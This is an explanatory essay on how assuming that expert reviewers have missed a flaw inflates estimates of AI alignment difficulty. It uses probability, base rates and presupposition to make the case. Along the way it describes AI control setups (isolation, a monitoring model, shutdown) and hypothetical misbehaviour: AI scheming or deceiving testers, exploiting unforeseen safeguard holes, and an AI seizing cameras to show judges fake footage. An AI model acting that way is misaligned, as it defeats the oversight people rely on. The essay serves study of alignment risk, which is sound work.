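# How Assuming Expert Failure Distorts Arguments About AI Alignment Difficulty

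## What the argument looks like and the ideas needed to judge it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this is, and they disagree most about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some expect ordinary engineering, with its cycle of testing and repair, to be enough. Others expect a superintelligence built by anything like present methods to kill everyone. Many arguments for the second view rest on an easily overlooked assumption that a failure will happen. For example, they assume that careful reviewers will have missed a flaw, or that the AI will find a hole in its safeguards that nobody foresaw, and reason from there.

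An invented conversation shows the step. An engineer at an AI company presents a plan for using a powerful new model. The model will run on machines with no internet connection, a second model will read everything it writes, and staff can shut it down within a minute. A critic asks what happens if the model behaves well only during tests. The engineer says the team also checked its behaviour in ordinary use, with no sign of a test, and found no difference. The critic asks what happens if the second model misses violations. The engineer says the team planted two thousand fake ones, and the second model flagged all but three. When the critic asks what happens if the shutdown command fails, the engineer says someone will cut the power, which the team has rehearsed. The critic goes over the plan again and says she can't find a hole in it, but that the reviewers must have missed something.

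She may well be right. But unlike her questions, her closing remark doesn't identify a way the plan could fail, so it gives the engineer nothing to check. She could have said the same about any plan before reading it.

### Overlooked flaws and unforeseen exploits

The remark can express two different arguments. The reviewer argument assumes that careful experts will overlook a serious flaw in a plan and approve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known advocate of the view that misaligned AI would be lethal, holds a blunt version of this argument. He thinks the field of AI safety could not recognise real progress if it occurred, which would mean that the field's approval of a plan is little evidence that the plan is sound.

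*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) presents a newer version of the argument, about handing alignment research over to AI agents. Human approval shapes what these agents produce more strongly than it shapes human research, so the remaining errors will cluster where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper concludes that the agents could produce a badly misleading safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. This goes further than the critic's remark because it explains why reviewers would miss errors and suggests where to look for them.

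The exploit argument assumes that a superintelligence will find a way round any safeguard humans design. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay hostile to the argument, quotes a short version from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "if a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed." Yudkowsky has given the example of someone in the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner but still can't tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. A superintelligence might likewise use facts about human minds or the physical world that no reviewer has learned.

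These arguments need different evidence. A flawless panel of reviewers would defeat the reviewer argument, but the exploit argument might still hold if the vulnerability lies in something no human knows. The reviewer argument doesn't require superintelligence, since even a tired inspector can pass a cracked bridge. In conversation, people often switch from one argument to the other, as when a critic who is told that the reviewers are very good answers that the AI will be better.

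### The terms, with everyday examples

Developers train AI systems on measures that stand in for what they want, and a system can do well on the measure while missing the intention. This alignment problem resembles everyday ones. If a school wants pupils to read more and pays them for each book they log, they will log many books, including some they haven't read.

The closest everyday comparison to superintelligence is a chess program on a phone. An ordinary player cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. The exploit argument likewise depends on being certain of the outcome without knowing the means. How far the comparison holds is disputable, since a player given a large enough handicap in pieces can beat any chess program. The word "superintelligence" has also become ambiguous. *Trump's superintelligence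 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The arguments about alignment use the older, narrower meaning, a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

The remaining terms come from probability. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another:

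P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is what one takes as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) has an example from American mortality. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000 died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, so the chance of dying given that the person was that old was 8.2%.

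The order of the two terms matters a great deal. Of the Americans who died, 57% were 75 or older, but nobody would conclude that 57% of Americans in that age group died. The same mistake is harder to spot in arguments about expert review. Even if experts had approved the plans behind nearly every engineering disaster, it would not follow that nearly every approved plan ends in disaster.

Another mistake is to ignore part of what one knows. *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an essay criticising one of MIRI's arguments, gives the example of Bob, a vet. Bob can prescribe medications, and people who can prescribe medications can probably prescribe Ozempic. Inferring that Bob probably can too ignores his job, since vets can't prescribe it. The critic in the invented conversation risks a similar mistake if she reasons from what happens to plans in general when she has just heard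 what this team tested. The ignored information could also count against the plan, since a plan for controlling something unprecedented may be more fragile than the average plan.

A base rate is how often something happens in a stated class of comparable cases. The 0.87% and the 8.2% are both base rates that could apply to the same person, and they differ more than ninefold because their classes differ. Much of the disagreement over assumed failure is about which class to use. *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (an AI with human-level ability across most tasks), sets out the pessimistic case as a syllogism. Aligning such an AI is a large engineering task; humans have never completed one without at least one mistake; one mistake in the alignment leaves the AI unaligned; and an unaligned AI will, given time, act against human survival.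 One reply said that the history of satellite launches contains plenty of mistakes, but most individual launches contained none. Another said that deep learning systems are notorious for working despite mistakes in them. Both replies concern the same weakness in the argument. The base rate of at least one mistake somewhere in a project is close to 100%, but the syllogism does not give the base rate for the much narrower class of serious flaws left in the version that matters.

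A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over its rival:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | hypothesis) / P(observation | rival)

Suppose a medical test comes back positive for 80% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. A positive result is eight times as likely if the patient is ill, so it multiplies the odds of illness by eight. If one person in a hundred has the illness, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99, which is a probability of about 7.5%. The patient is still probably well despite the high ratio, because the base rate of one in a hundred is low. A test that came back positive for everyone would have a ratio of 1, so its result would not change the odds.

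Expert review works like such a test. If, hypothetically, reviewers pass 90% of sound plans and 30% of seriously flawed ones, a pass triples the odds that a plan is sound. If they pass every plan, a pass doesn't change the odds.

### Assuming, estimating and observing

A homeowner who says "suppose the roof leaks" and moves the piano is making an assumption. It may be sensible whatever the state of the roof, but it gives no reason to believe the roof leaks. A surveyor's estimate that one in five roofs of this age and type leaks does give a reason, and so does finding a wet patch in the attic.

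For a safety plan, an assumed failure takes the form "suppose the reviewers missed a serious flaw". An estimate needs two numbers. The flaw rate is the probability that a plan contains a serious flaw before anyone reviews it. The miss rate is the probability that review passes a plan, given that it contains such a flaw (30% in the invented figures above). An observation is an actual flaw that someone can point to.

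Probability theory distinguishes supposing a claim from believing it. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* presents the standard rule for changing one's mind, which is that after learning E, a person's confidence in any claim should equal their earlier confidence in it on the supposition of E. What a person thinks on the supposition of E therefore determines how they should respond to learning E, but they should make that change only once they learn it. Someone can be 90% sure that a missed flaw would lead to catastrophe without having a settled view on whether there is a missed flaw.

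People don't always follow this rule. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of psychological studies, found that people who explain or imagine a possibility afterwards express more confidence that it is true. The article proposes that the task makes them temporarily treat the possibility as true, which changes what information they look for and how they weigh it, at the expense of the alternatives. If that is right, someone who spends an evening working out how a superintelligence would escape could become more confident that one would, without learning anything new about AI. Imagining a successful launch should have the opposite effect.

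Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, found a different gap, between the probabilities people give after learning a fact and those they give after only supposing it. They showed Princeton undergraduates decks of twenty cards, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. Each student drew a card face down. Some students saw one half and judged the probability of what was on the other, while the rest were only asked to suppose what the first half showed. The right answer was the same either way, but the students who supposed were off by 16 percentage points on average, against 9 for those who saw. In a later experiment, on Bill Clinton's results in the 1992 election, students who learned the outcome in one swing state put the chance of the same outcome in another at 64% on average. Students who only supposed the first outcome gave 53%, close to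 the 51% given by students who heard nothing about another state.

Dwelling on a supposition seems to make people surer that it is true, while briefly entertaining one seems to barely change what they think would follow from it. Either error would distort an argument that starts from an assumed failure. The size of the effect may be different among AI researchers arguing about their own subject, because they have far more practice with the question in front of them than undergraduates guessing at cards.

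A mathematical proof can also make a possible failure seem likely. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that for any finite set of tests, there exists a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that passes every test but is catastrophically unsafe on some input outside the set. The proof constructs a policy that behaves safely on every tested input and has a hidden trigger on an untested one. Such an input is always available because possible inputs vastly outnumber any feasible list of tests. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce such a policy. Similarly, for any job interview there is a possible impostor who would answer every question perfectly, but employers still hold interviews because they care how many such impostors apply.

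*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is a good example of observation. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly working against its developers. To check the argument's logic, two of them reviewed separate branches and then criticised each other's work. They listed each "defeater", a specific objection to a specific claim, and marked the ones DeepMind had already found. One defeater was that the headline claim went beyond the evidence, which concerned scheming in a particular internal deployment. Another was that a model capable of stealth but unaware of its own situation could still do severe harm, because its input might contain the information it lacked.

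These gaps in the argument for safety do not mean the model is dangerous, and the list leaves out anything both reviewers overlooked. But anyone can check the items on it, and DeepMind can repair them. The list is mixed evidence about experts in general, since some experts let the gaps through and others caught them.

### "Suppose the experts miss something"

What, then, may anyone conclude about the difficulty of alignment from a sentence that begins "suppose the experts miss something"?

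Thoughtful people have good reasons to start by assuming that expert reviewers have missed a flaw. Expert reviewers have approved drugs and spacecraft that went on to kill people. Security engineers routinely assume that an attacker has thought of something they have not, a habit called the "security mindset". Wrongly trusting the reviewers may also do far more harm than wrongly doubting them. The first critical try is the first deployment of an AI able to cause irreversible catastrophe if it is misaligned, and a flaw discovered only then could be discovered too late to fix. It is also a little unfair to demand that the critic name the flaw, because anything the reviewers missed is probably something she would miss too.

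But she would also be unable to name a flaw if the plan were sound, which is why the argument attracts distrust. No review could answer her, since the reviewers might have got a clean report wrong too. Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company and so have a stake in the debate, compare this reasoning to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, and every friendly act is compatible with a plot, but poisoning is implausible without specific evidence. An optimist could also use the same reasoning to suppose that the engineers' safeguards work for some reason the critics have missed.

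Someone can distrust this step without thinking AI is safe. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, grants that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely. For such a critic, the dispute is about how far assuming that experts will fail can raise the estimate from "plausible" toward 98%.

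## Decide what the assumption of failure is for

When a town council says "suppose the river rises four metres", it may be checking whether a planned flood wall would hold, deciding which streets should get new pumps, or warning residents to expect a flood that high by spring. Only the warning implies that such a flood is likely. The wall's designers also need a rough sense of the odds, because a forty-metre flood is too unlikely to build for, but they can do their job well while believing that the river will probably never rise four metres.

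People can use "Suppose the reviewers missed a flaw" to test a design, choose what to work on, or make a forecast. They make a mistake when they accept the assumption as a test of the design and later count it as evidence that the design will fail.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished between people's reasons for assuming the worst. He wrote it just after noticing that he had confused two of them.

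One reason to assume failure is that something is optimising against you. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. The harmful actions they would overlook may be a tiny fraction of all possible actions, but their rarity gives little comfort because the AI is searching for them. This is a prediction, and it is close to the exploit argument. Someone could reject it by denying that anything is searching for such actions, or that there are any within reach to find. The prediction is also conditional. The example begins with an AI that is already misaligned, so it can't show how likely misalignment is.

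A different reason is that most of the models training could produce are bad. Developers train a model by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts it in many small steps, each meant to improve its score. Some researchers argue that this procedure has more routes to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one. If so, training will probably produce a deceptive model even though nothing in the procedure is designed to produce one. This is also a forecast, but it depends on what proportion of the models that training might find are aligned. If half are, Shlegeris points out, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving.

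He had confused these two reasons. Against an adversary, closing nine holes out of ten may achieve almost nothing, because the adversary will use the tenth. Gradient descent isn't an adversary, so for misaligned models that could get through training, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all." *The Alignment Trap* proves that an unsafe policy passing every test always exists, which is alarming if something is searching for that policy. If nothing is, the important number is how common such policies are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

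A researcher may also assume failure without predicting disaster. She may want a solution that works whatever the facts turn out to be, and so assume bad ones. Or she may think that things will probably go well, but that her work would make the most difference if they went badly. In either case, she can agree that her scenario is far-fetched and still have a reason to study it.

Shlegeris also describes removing many small risks, which he calls "Murphyjitsu". He doesn't think it likely that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and poison it, but he guesses that there are perhaps a hundred dangers about as plausible, and he thinks removing them is worth some people's time. Listing a danger this way doesn't predict that it will occur, but the whole list can amount to a prediction that at least one will. The probability of that depends heavily on how likely each danger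 is, which nobody knows well. A hundred independent dangers with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance that at least one occurs, but if each has a 0.1% chance, the figure is under 10%.

A last reason to assume failure, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. Assuming failure for this reason is plainly a forecast. It relies on a base rate, so anyone making it has to choose which class of plans to use.

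Mary Phuong, who gave Shlegeris suggestions on the essay, proposed reducing these reasons for assuming failure to two questions. When should you believe that things will go badly, because they in fact will? And when should you focus your efforts on the cases where they go badly? The first question covers adversaries, spaces of mostly bad options and the planning fallacy. Wanting a general solution and wanting to make the most difference fall under the second. Murphyjitsu does too, unless someone adds up the failures it lists to estimate how likely failure is.

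### Security mindset

Yudkowsky uses "security mindset" to mean something narrower than the habit of assuming that an attacker has thought of something you haven't. He explains the term in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist.

Coral starts with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one quickly. Coral adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the presence of some process that selects for strange states of the system, including ones the designer never imagined.

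Most programmers can imagine attacks and block them, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. Take a computer that stores its users' passwords in a file. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the file, so he hides it. Then he encrypts it and hides the key. He could encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on until he had hidden seven keys. But an intruder who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will find the other five the same way. The chances of failure are not independent, so the extra keys add much less security than they seem to.

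A programmer with security mindset doesn't like having to assume that nobody can read the password file. So she stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords. The argument for the system's safety therefore no longer depends on keeping intruders away from the file, though she still tries to do that, and Coral is quick to say that the system isn't perfectly safe. Yudkowsky advises resting the safety argument on as few assumptions as possible, and worrying about mistakes in one's own reasoning at least as much as about clever enemies.

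Someone with this mindset could have helped the engineer in the invented conversation by asking whether one event could defeat the isolated machine, the monitoring model and the shutdown command together. If the same administrator's account controls the network, the monitoring and the shutdown, stealing one password might be enough. The engineer can check whether one account controls all three.

In an aside from the dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls proposing to measure how fast an AI system was improving, so that it would not do too much thinking unsupervised if a breakthrough came overnight. The person he was talking to said that such rapid improvement seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that a designer shouldn't have "to guess how fast the AGI might improve". A better system, he argued, would suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, whether that took a month or a millisecond, and wait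 for a programmer.

In this reply, Yudkowsky says that the design shouldn't depend on whether rapid improvement is likely, and he doesn't claim that it is. The other person had treated a design rule as a forecast and disputed the forecast, which is a common mistake among people who find worries about AI exaggerated. Someone who thinks overnight breakthroughs are very improbable can still want the pause if it has few drawbacks.

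The same dialogue also makes forecasts, such as Coral's claim that nobody who lacks security mindset ever manages to secure a system of any complexity. That claim can be checked against the historical record, which is mixed. In a comment on the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a reader who had worked for a consultancy on identity theft observed that banks spend far less on preventing fraud than security experts would like, lose a tolerable amount every year, and stay in business. The reader concluded that treating every vulnerability as dangerous may suit the design of one piece of software but not the allocation of money across an industry. Banks can reimburse their customers, while the first critical try at AI alignment may offer no comparable remedy. That difference is a reason to design AI more cautiously, but it doesn't make a given flaw more likely to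 exist.

### The cryptographer's eavesdropper

Cryptographers have a well-developed version of the design test. Shlegeris imagines a cryptographer looking for a way to communicate privately when an eavesdropper reads every message. A sceptic objects that nobody is spying on most people's messages most of the time. The cryptographer agrees, but a method that defeats a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one, and the reverse isn't true. For this reason, cryptographers choose a pessimistic threat model, which is a description of what an attacker can do.

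Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applies the same approach to AI in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he rejects or repairs the method and starts again. In one story, an AI chooses plans by how good their predicted results look on video to human judges. The AI understands the world better than the judges, so it finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show them convincing fake footage.

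That story is enough for Christiano to reject the method, though he says he doesn't know if or when such a failure would happen. He thinks it is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. He keeps his probabilities separate from his design test throughout, and puts the chance of finding a method that passes the test at 25–50%. Someone who read only his failure stories could easily think he was repeatedly predicting disaster.

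Christiano's stories can also fail. In one, an AI predicts events by simulating the world at the level of atoms. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. Christiano let that fact about the world count against the failure he had assumed. He then found a more realistic version of the story with the same basic problem, so the method was still in doubt.

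A method can fail this test and still work well in practice if the conditions that would break it never arise. Researchers who reject every method with an imaginable failure may end up working on complicated schemes when a simpler one would have worked. Christiano accepts that his standard may be impossible to meet. If every method does have a plausible failure story, nobody can have that kind of guarantee, but the chance that a particular method fails could still be anything from tiny to overwhelming.

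### Wentworth's argument for working on the bad cases

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used assumed failure to choose what to work on in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). "Worlds" here are ways things could turn out, given what we don't know. The argument has four steps:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and try again until it works.
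2. If this works for alignment, humanity probably survives, because people will see the problems and fix them.
3. So the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds in which trial and error fails for some reason.
4. So people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on those worlds.

Wentworth then describes how trial and error could fail. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or an AI might behave well to deceive its testers. Those possibilities are well known, and he thinks others are more robust. One is that people hide problems from themselves. For example, a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard, so the developers write programs that fail silently. Wentworth thinks training an AI on human approval similarly fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

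People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, get a design that works, and share it with the world without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal the harm. And some goals can't be measured at all. You can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether he should.

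These examples are some evidence that trial and error can fail, since companies do hide problems and lead did poison people. Wentworth anticipates the objection that humanity has survived these failures, and answers that twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out the species. But the four steps don't depend on how often trial and error fails, which we can illustrate with some invented numbers.

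Suppose that trial and error works in 90% of worlds, and that catastrophe follows in 1% of those worlds and in 80% of the rest. The total risk is then 8.9%, and nine-tenths of it lies in worlds where trial and error fails. If trial and error instead works in only 10% of worlds, with the other figures unchanged, the total risk is 72.1%, nearly all of it in worlds where trial and error fails. Wentworth's advice is the same in both cases, although one risk is eight times the other. Using Step 3 as a forecast confuses the probability that trial and error failed, given a catastrophe, with the probability of catastrophe. This is the same mistake as the one about the age of Americans who died, but it is easier to miss because the advice is reasonable.

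Wentworth does expect trial and error to fail, but he needs other arguments to show that it will. A later exchange gives examples. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the alignment researcher Max Harms considers a very careful team that starts with a fairly powerful AI, more or less under control, and tries to improve it step by step until it is fully corrigible, meaning that it reliably lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms and Wentworth agree that the team would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance. Thinking aloud, Harms puts the chance of doom at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these risks are independent, the team has about an 11% chance of success (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3).

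In the comments, Wentworth disputes a premise behind those figures. Harms had expected a roughly corrigible AI to search its own mind for hidden schemes and report them. Wentworth replies that training can reward an AI for producing text that looks like the result of such a search, but doesn't directly pressure it to search. Harms answers that behaviour is still evidence, as a pupil's answers are evidence that she understands algebra, particularly when the teacher sets harder questions and leaves the room. Readers can take either side and know what would change their minds, because both men are now arguing about what a particular kind of training produces.

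### Two replies to the argument

Wentworth's four steps divide worlds into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. A critic can reply that difficulty lies on a spectrum, and that there may be worlds in between where trial and error works only because researchers spent years improving it, or where it fails but reveals a problem early enough for someone to find a better method. Work on ordinary techniques would matter a great deal in those worlds. A defender of Wentworth can answer that such worlds are rare. Companies already fix the problems their customers notice, so it would be quite a coincidence if that effort fell just short and a little extra research of the same kind made the difference. The two sides disagree about how likely each level of difficulty is, which is an empirical question that the four steps don't settle.

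Another reply is that present work affects whether trial and error works. That depends partly on whether developers can contain an AI while they test it and see what it is thinking. They could also keep some of their detection tools out of training, so that no model learns to pass those tools' checks. If science has almost never solved a hard problem without experiments, then making experiments possible may be more likely to succeed than trying to solve alignment without them.

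This reply fails if the obstacles to repeated attempts can't be removed. Capabilities may jump suddenly whatever anyone does, and we may learn little from early tests about the system that matters. But someone who is unsure about that should give some weight to work that would make repeated attempts possible. People who fear that problems will stay hidden and people who want to make trial and error work also both have reason to want tools for reading a model's internal workings.

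### When aiming at bad worlds pays

Work helps more when the outcome is already close. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks Coral to advise a drone company whose founder, Mr Topaz, doesn't take security seriously. Amber argues that raising the company's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. The odds against Mr Topaz are perhaps 1,000,000 to 1, and good advice, tactfully delivered, might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. His chance of success would still round to 0.0%. For a project with a 15% chance, it would be worth looking for ways to reach 30% or even 80%.

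The curve behind this is the logistic function, which is S-shaped. If a stands for the amount of alignment progress and d for the difficulty of the problem, both on a suitable scale, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Each unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The table shows the effect of a fivefold increase in the odds from different starting points.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
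|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 85% | 96.6% | 11.6 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

The gain from a small improvement is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. It is largest when P is 50%, at about 25 times the gain at 1% or 99%. Shlegeris concludes that people who think catastrophe is less than 50% likely should aim at worlds somewhat worse than they expect, and people who think it is more than 50% likely should aim at somewhat better ones, because small improvements help more where the odds are closer to even. So someone who considers catastrophe nearly certain can't use this reasoning to justify working on the very worst cases.

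The likelihood of each world matters as well. Suppose a researcher gives 70% to an easy world where humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, 25% to a hard world where it has a 1% chance, and 5% to a middle world where it has a 50% chance. She can choose among projects that each double the odds of survival in one of these worlds and do nothing in the others. The easy-world project raises the overall chance of survival by 0.35 percentage points, the hard-world project by 0.25, and the middle-world project by 0.83. She should therefore choose the middle-world project, even though she thinks that world is only 5% likely, and she shouldn't describe it as the future she expects.

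If she instead gave the middle world 1% and the hard world 29%, the middle-world project would add only 0.17 points and become the worst of the three. So it matters to Wentworth's case whether intermediate worlds are rare. The hard-world project adds little under either set of figures. It would look better if it could multiply the odds there by fifty, so anyone who recommends working on very bad worlds needs a reason to think the work would be unusually effective in them. A project that turned just two percentage points of hard worlds into easy ones, by making repeated attempts possible, would add almost two points to the overall chance of survival, more than any of the others.

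Choosing to work on an unlikely world is different from believing in it, and Yudkowsky warns against confusing the two. When Amber despairs of Mr Topaz, she suggests assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can only win if it is. Coral asks whether she does this often. Someone who does it repeatedly will soon be planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. Five convenient assumptions with a 30% chance each, if they are independent, have about a 0.2% chance of all being true. The same calculation applies to inconvenient assumptions. A person who assumes that the reviewers, the monitoring, the containment and the shutdown all fail may also be describing a very improbable world, unless one cause would produce several of these failures.

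### Spotting the slide into a forecast

You can find out what an assumed failure is for by giving it a low probability and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reviewers missed a fatal flaw in the engineer's plan, "The monitoring model shouldn't be the only safeguard" is still good advice as long as a second safeguard is easy to add, because the loss would be so large. "Someone should study how reviewers miss flaws" may still be good advice, depending on what else that person could be doing. "This plan will probably end in catastrophe" no longer follows. A speaker who wants that conclusion has to argue that the chance is much higher, either by estimating the flaw rate and the miss rate or by pointing to an actual flaw.

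The slide usually happens over several turns of a conversation. An engineer says that a missed flaw is unlikely. A critic answers, correctly, that a good design shouldn't rely on that, so the engineer adds a safeguard. Later the critic says the plan will probably fail, because they agreed to assume the reviewers had missed something. But the engineer agreed only that the plan should survive a missed flaw. If the new safeguard works at all, it has made a missed flaw less likely to end in catastrophe.

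## Work out what assuming failure does to a probability

The engineer and the critic could have kept clear of the muddle by putting numbers on the flaw. Take some invented ones. Half of all plans like the engineer's contain a fatal flaw, meaning a serious flaw that would lead to catastrophe if nobody fixed it. Reviewers catch 60% of these flaws and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 plans, 50 are sound, and all of those pass. The reviewers reject 30 of the 50 flawed ones and pass the other 20. So 70 plans pass, 20 of them flawed, and the chance that a plan has a fatal flaw once it has passed is 20 in 70, or about 29%. In general, if reviewers raise no false alarms,

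P(flaw | pass) = (flaw rate × miss rate) / (flaw rate × miss rate + 1 − flaw rate)

which here is 0.2 / 0.7.

If we assume that the reviewers missed a fatal flaw, the probability that the plan has one rises to 100%, because the assumption includes the flaw. This cancels the effect of the review, which had lowered the estimate from 50% to 29%. As the table shows, the probability rises to 100% whoever the reviewers are.

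| Flaw rate | Miss rate | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after assuming a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 29% | 100% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 100% |
| 90% | 40% | 78% | 100% |

The bottom row should worry any engineer, because if nine plans in ten start out with a fatal flaw, mediocre review leaves most of the approved ones flawed too. A critic who believes this has a strong argument without assuming failure. But she has to say why she thinks the flaw rate is 90%, and the engineer can then dispute her reasons.

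The 29% in the first row also depends on the reviewers passing every sound plan. If they rejected half of the sound plans too, only 25 would pass alongside the 20 flawed ones, and the chance that a passing plan is flawed would rise to 44%. Reviewers who reject many plans aren't necessarily good at telling which ones are flawed.

### Reasoning backwards from an imagined flaw

An assumed failure can also change what someone believes about alignment as a whole. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard and a 60% chance that it is easy. She thinks a fatal flaw would survive review with probability 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. ("Survive" means that the flaw exists and the reviewers miss it.) Then she assumes that a fatal flaw has survived, and asks what that tells her about alignment:

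P(hard | surviving flaw) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.28 / 0.34 ≈ 82%

The researcher's calculation is correct, but it applies only if someone has found a flaw, and nobody has. A surviving flaw is seven times as probable if alignment is hard, so finding one would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7. If an outsider really found a fatal flaw in an approved plan, and would have been equally likely to find it whether alignment was hard or easy, she should move from 40% to about 82%. She has made that update after only imagining the discovery.

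An optimist can do the same thing by assuming that no fatal flaw survived review, which lowers the chance that alignment is hard to 0.12 / 0.66, or about 18%. The researcher's own figures give a 34% chance that a flaw survived and a 66% chance that none did. Weighting the two answers by those chances gives 0.34 × 82% + 0.66 × 18%, which is 40% again. The weighted average always equals the original estimate, so her estimate should change only if she finds out which supposition is true. If she considers only the supposition that a flaw survived and keeps the resulting answer, she is treating something she thought 34% likely as certain.

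Repetition makes the distortion worse. If she next imagines a fatal flaw surviving in a second, unrelated plan, another factor of 7 raises her probability to 97%. Doing the same for a third plan raises it above 99%, though nobody has opened a document.

Few people would do this with the numbers written down. It is easier to do in conversation, because the reasoning can become circular. Someone says that experts will miss the flaw because alignment is so hard, and a few minutes later says that alignment must be hard because even the experts miss the flaws.

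### What "what they missed" takes for granted

Wording can hide the assumption. The question "What did the reviewers miss?" seems open, but it implies that they missed something.

Philosophers of language call this a presupposition: information that a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. A presupposition usually remains when a speaker denies the sentence, turns it into a question, or puts "maybe" in front of it. "They will find what they missed", "They won't find what they missed" and "Maybe they'll never find what they missed" make different claims about whether the search will succeed, but all three presuppose that there is a flaw to find. An engineer who answers "We haven't found what we missed" has conceded,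 without noticing, that the flaw exists. To take that back, he has to say that there may have been nothing to miss, which can sound evasive.

Listeners tend to accept presuppositions without questioning them. If someone mentions "my sister", most people who didn't know about the sister add her to what they know. Linguists call this accommodation, and it happens most easily when the new information is unremarkable. "Reviewers miss things" is a very unremarkable claim, which probably makes people more likely to accept the much more specific claim about this plan without questioning it.

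The word "if" can leave open whether there is a flaw. "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" doesn't commit the speaker to there being a knave. Similarly, a critic who asks "If this plan has a fatal flaw, would these reviewers have caught it?" is asking about the miss rate without assuming anything about the flaw rate, and loses nothing by phrasing it this way.

Experimental evidence suggests that presuppositions can plant beliefs. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a short video of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, although the video showed no barn. She asked the others the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

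To test whether mentioning the barn was enough to cause the false memories, Loftus ran another experiment that compared presupposing an object with openly asking about it. After a film with no school bus in it, some students were asked whether they saw "the children getting on the school bus", others were asked whether they saw a school bus, and the rest got neither question. The experiment covered five such missing objects. A week later, students said they had seen them 29.2% of the time if the earlier question had presupposed the object, 15.6% if it had asked openly, and 8.4% if they had got neither question. Compared with getting neither question, open questions raised false memories by about 7 percentage points and presuppositions raised them by about 21.

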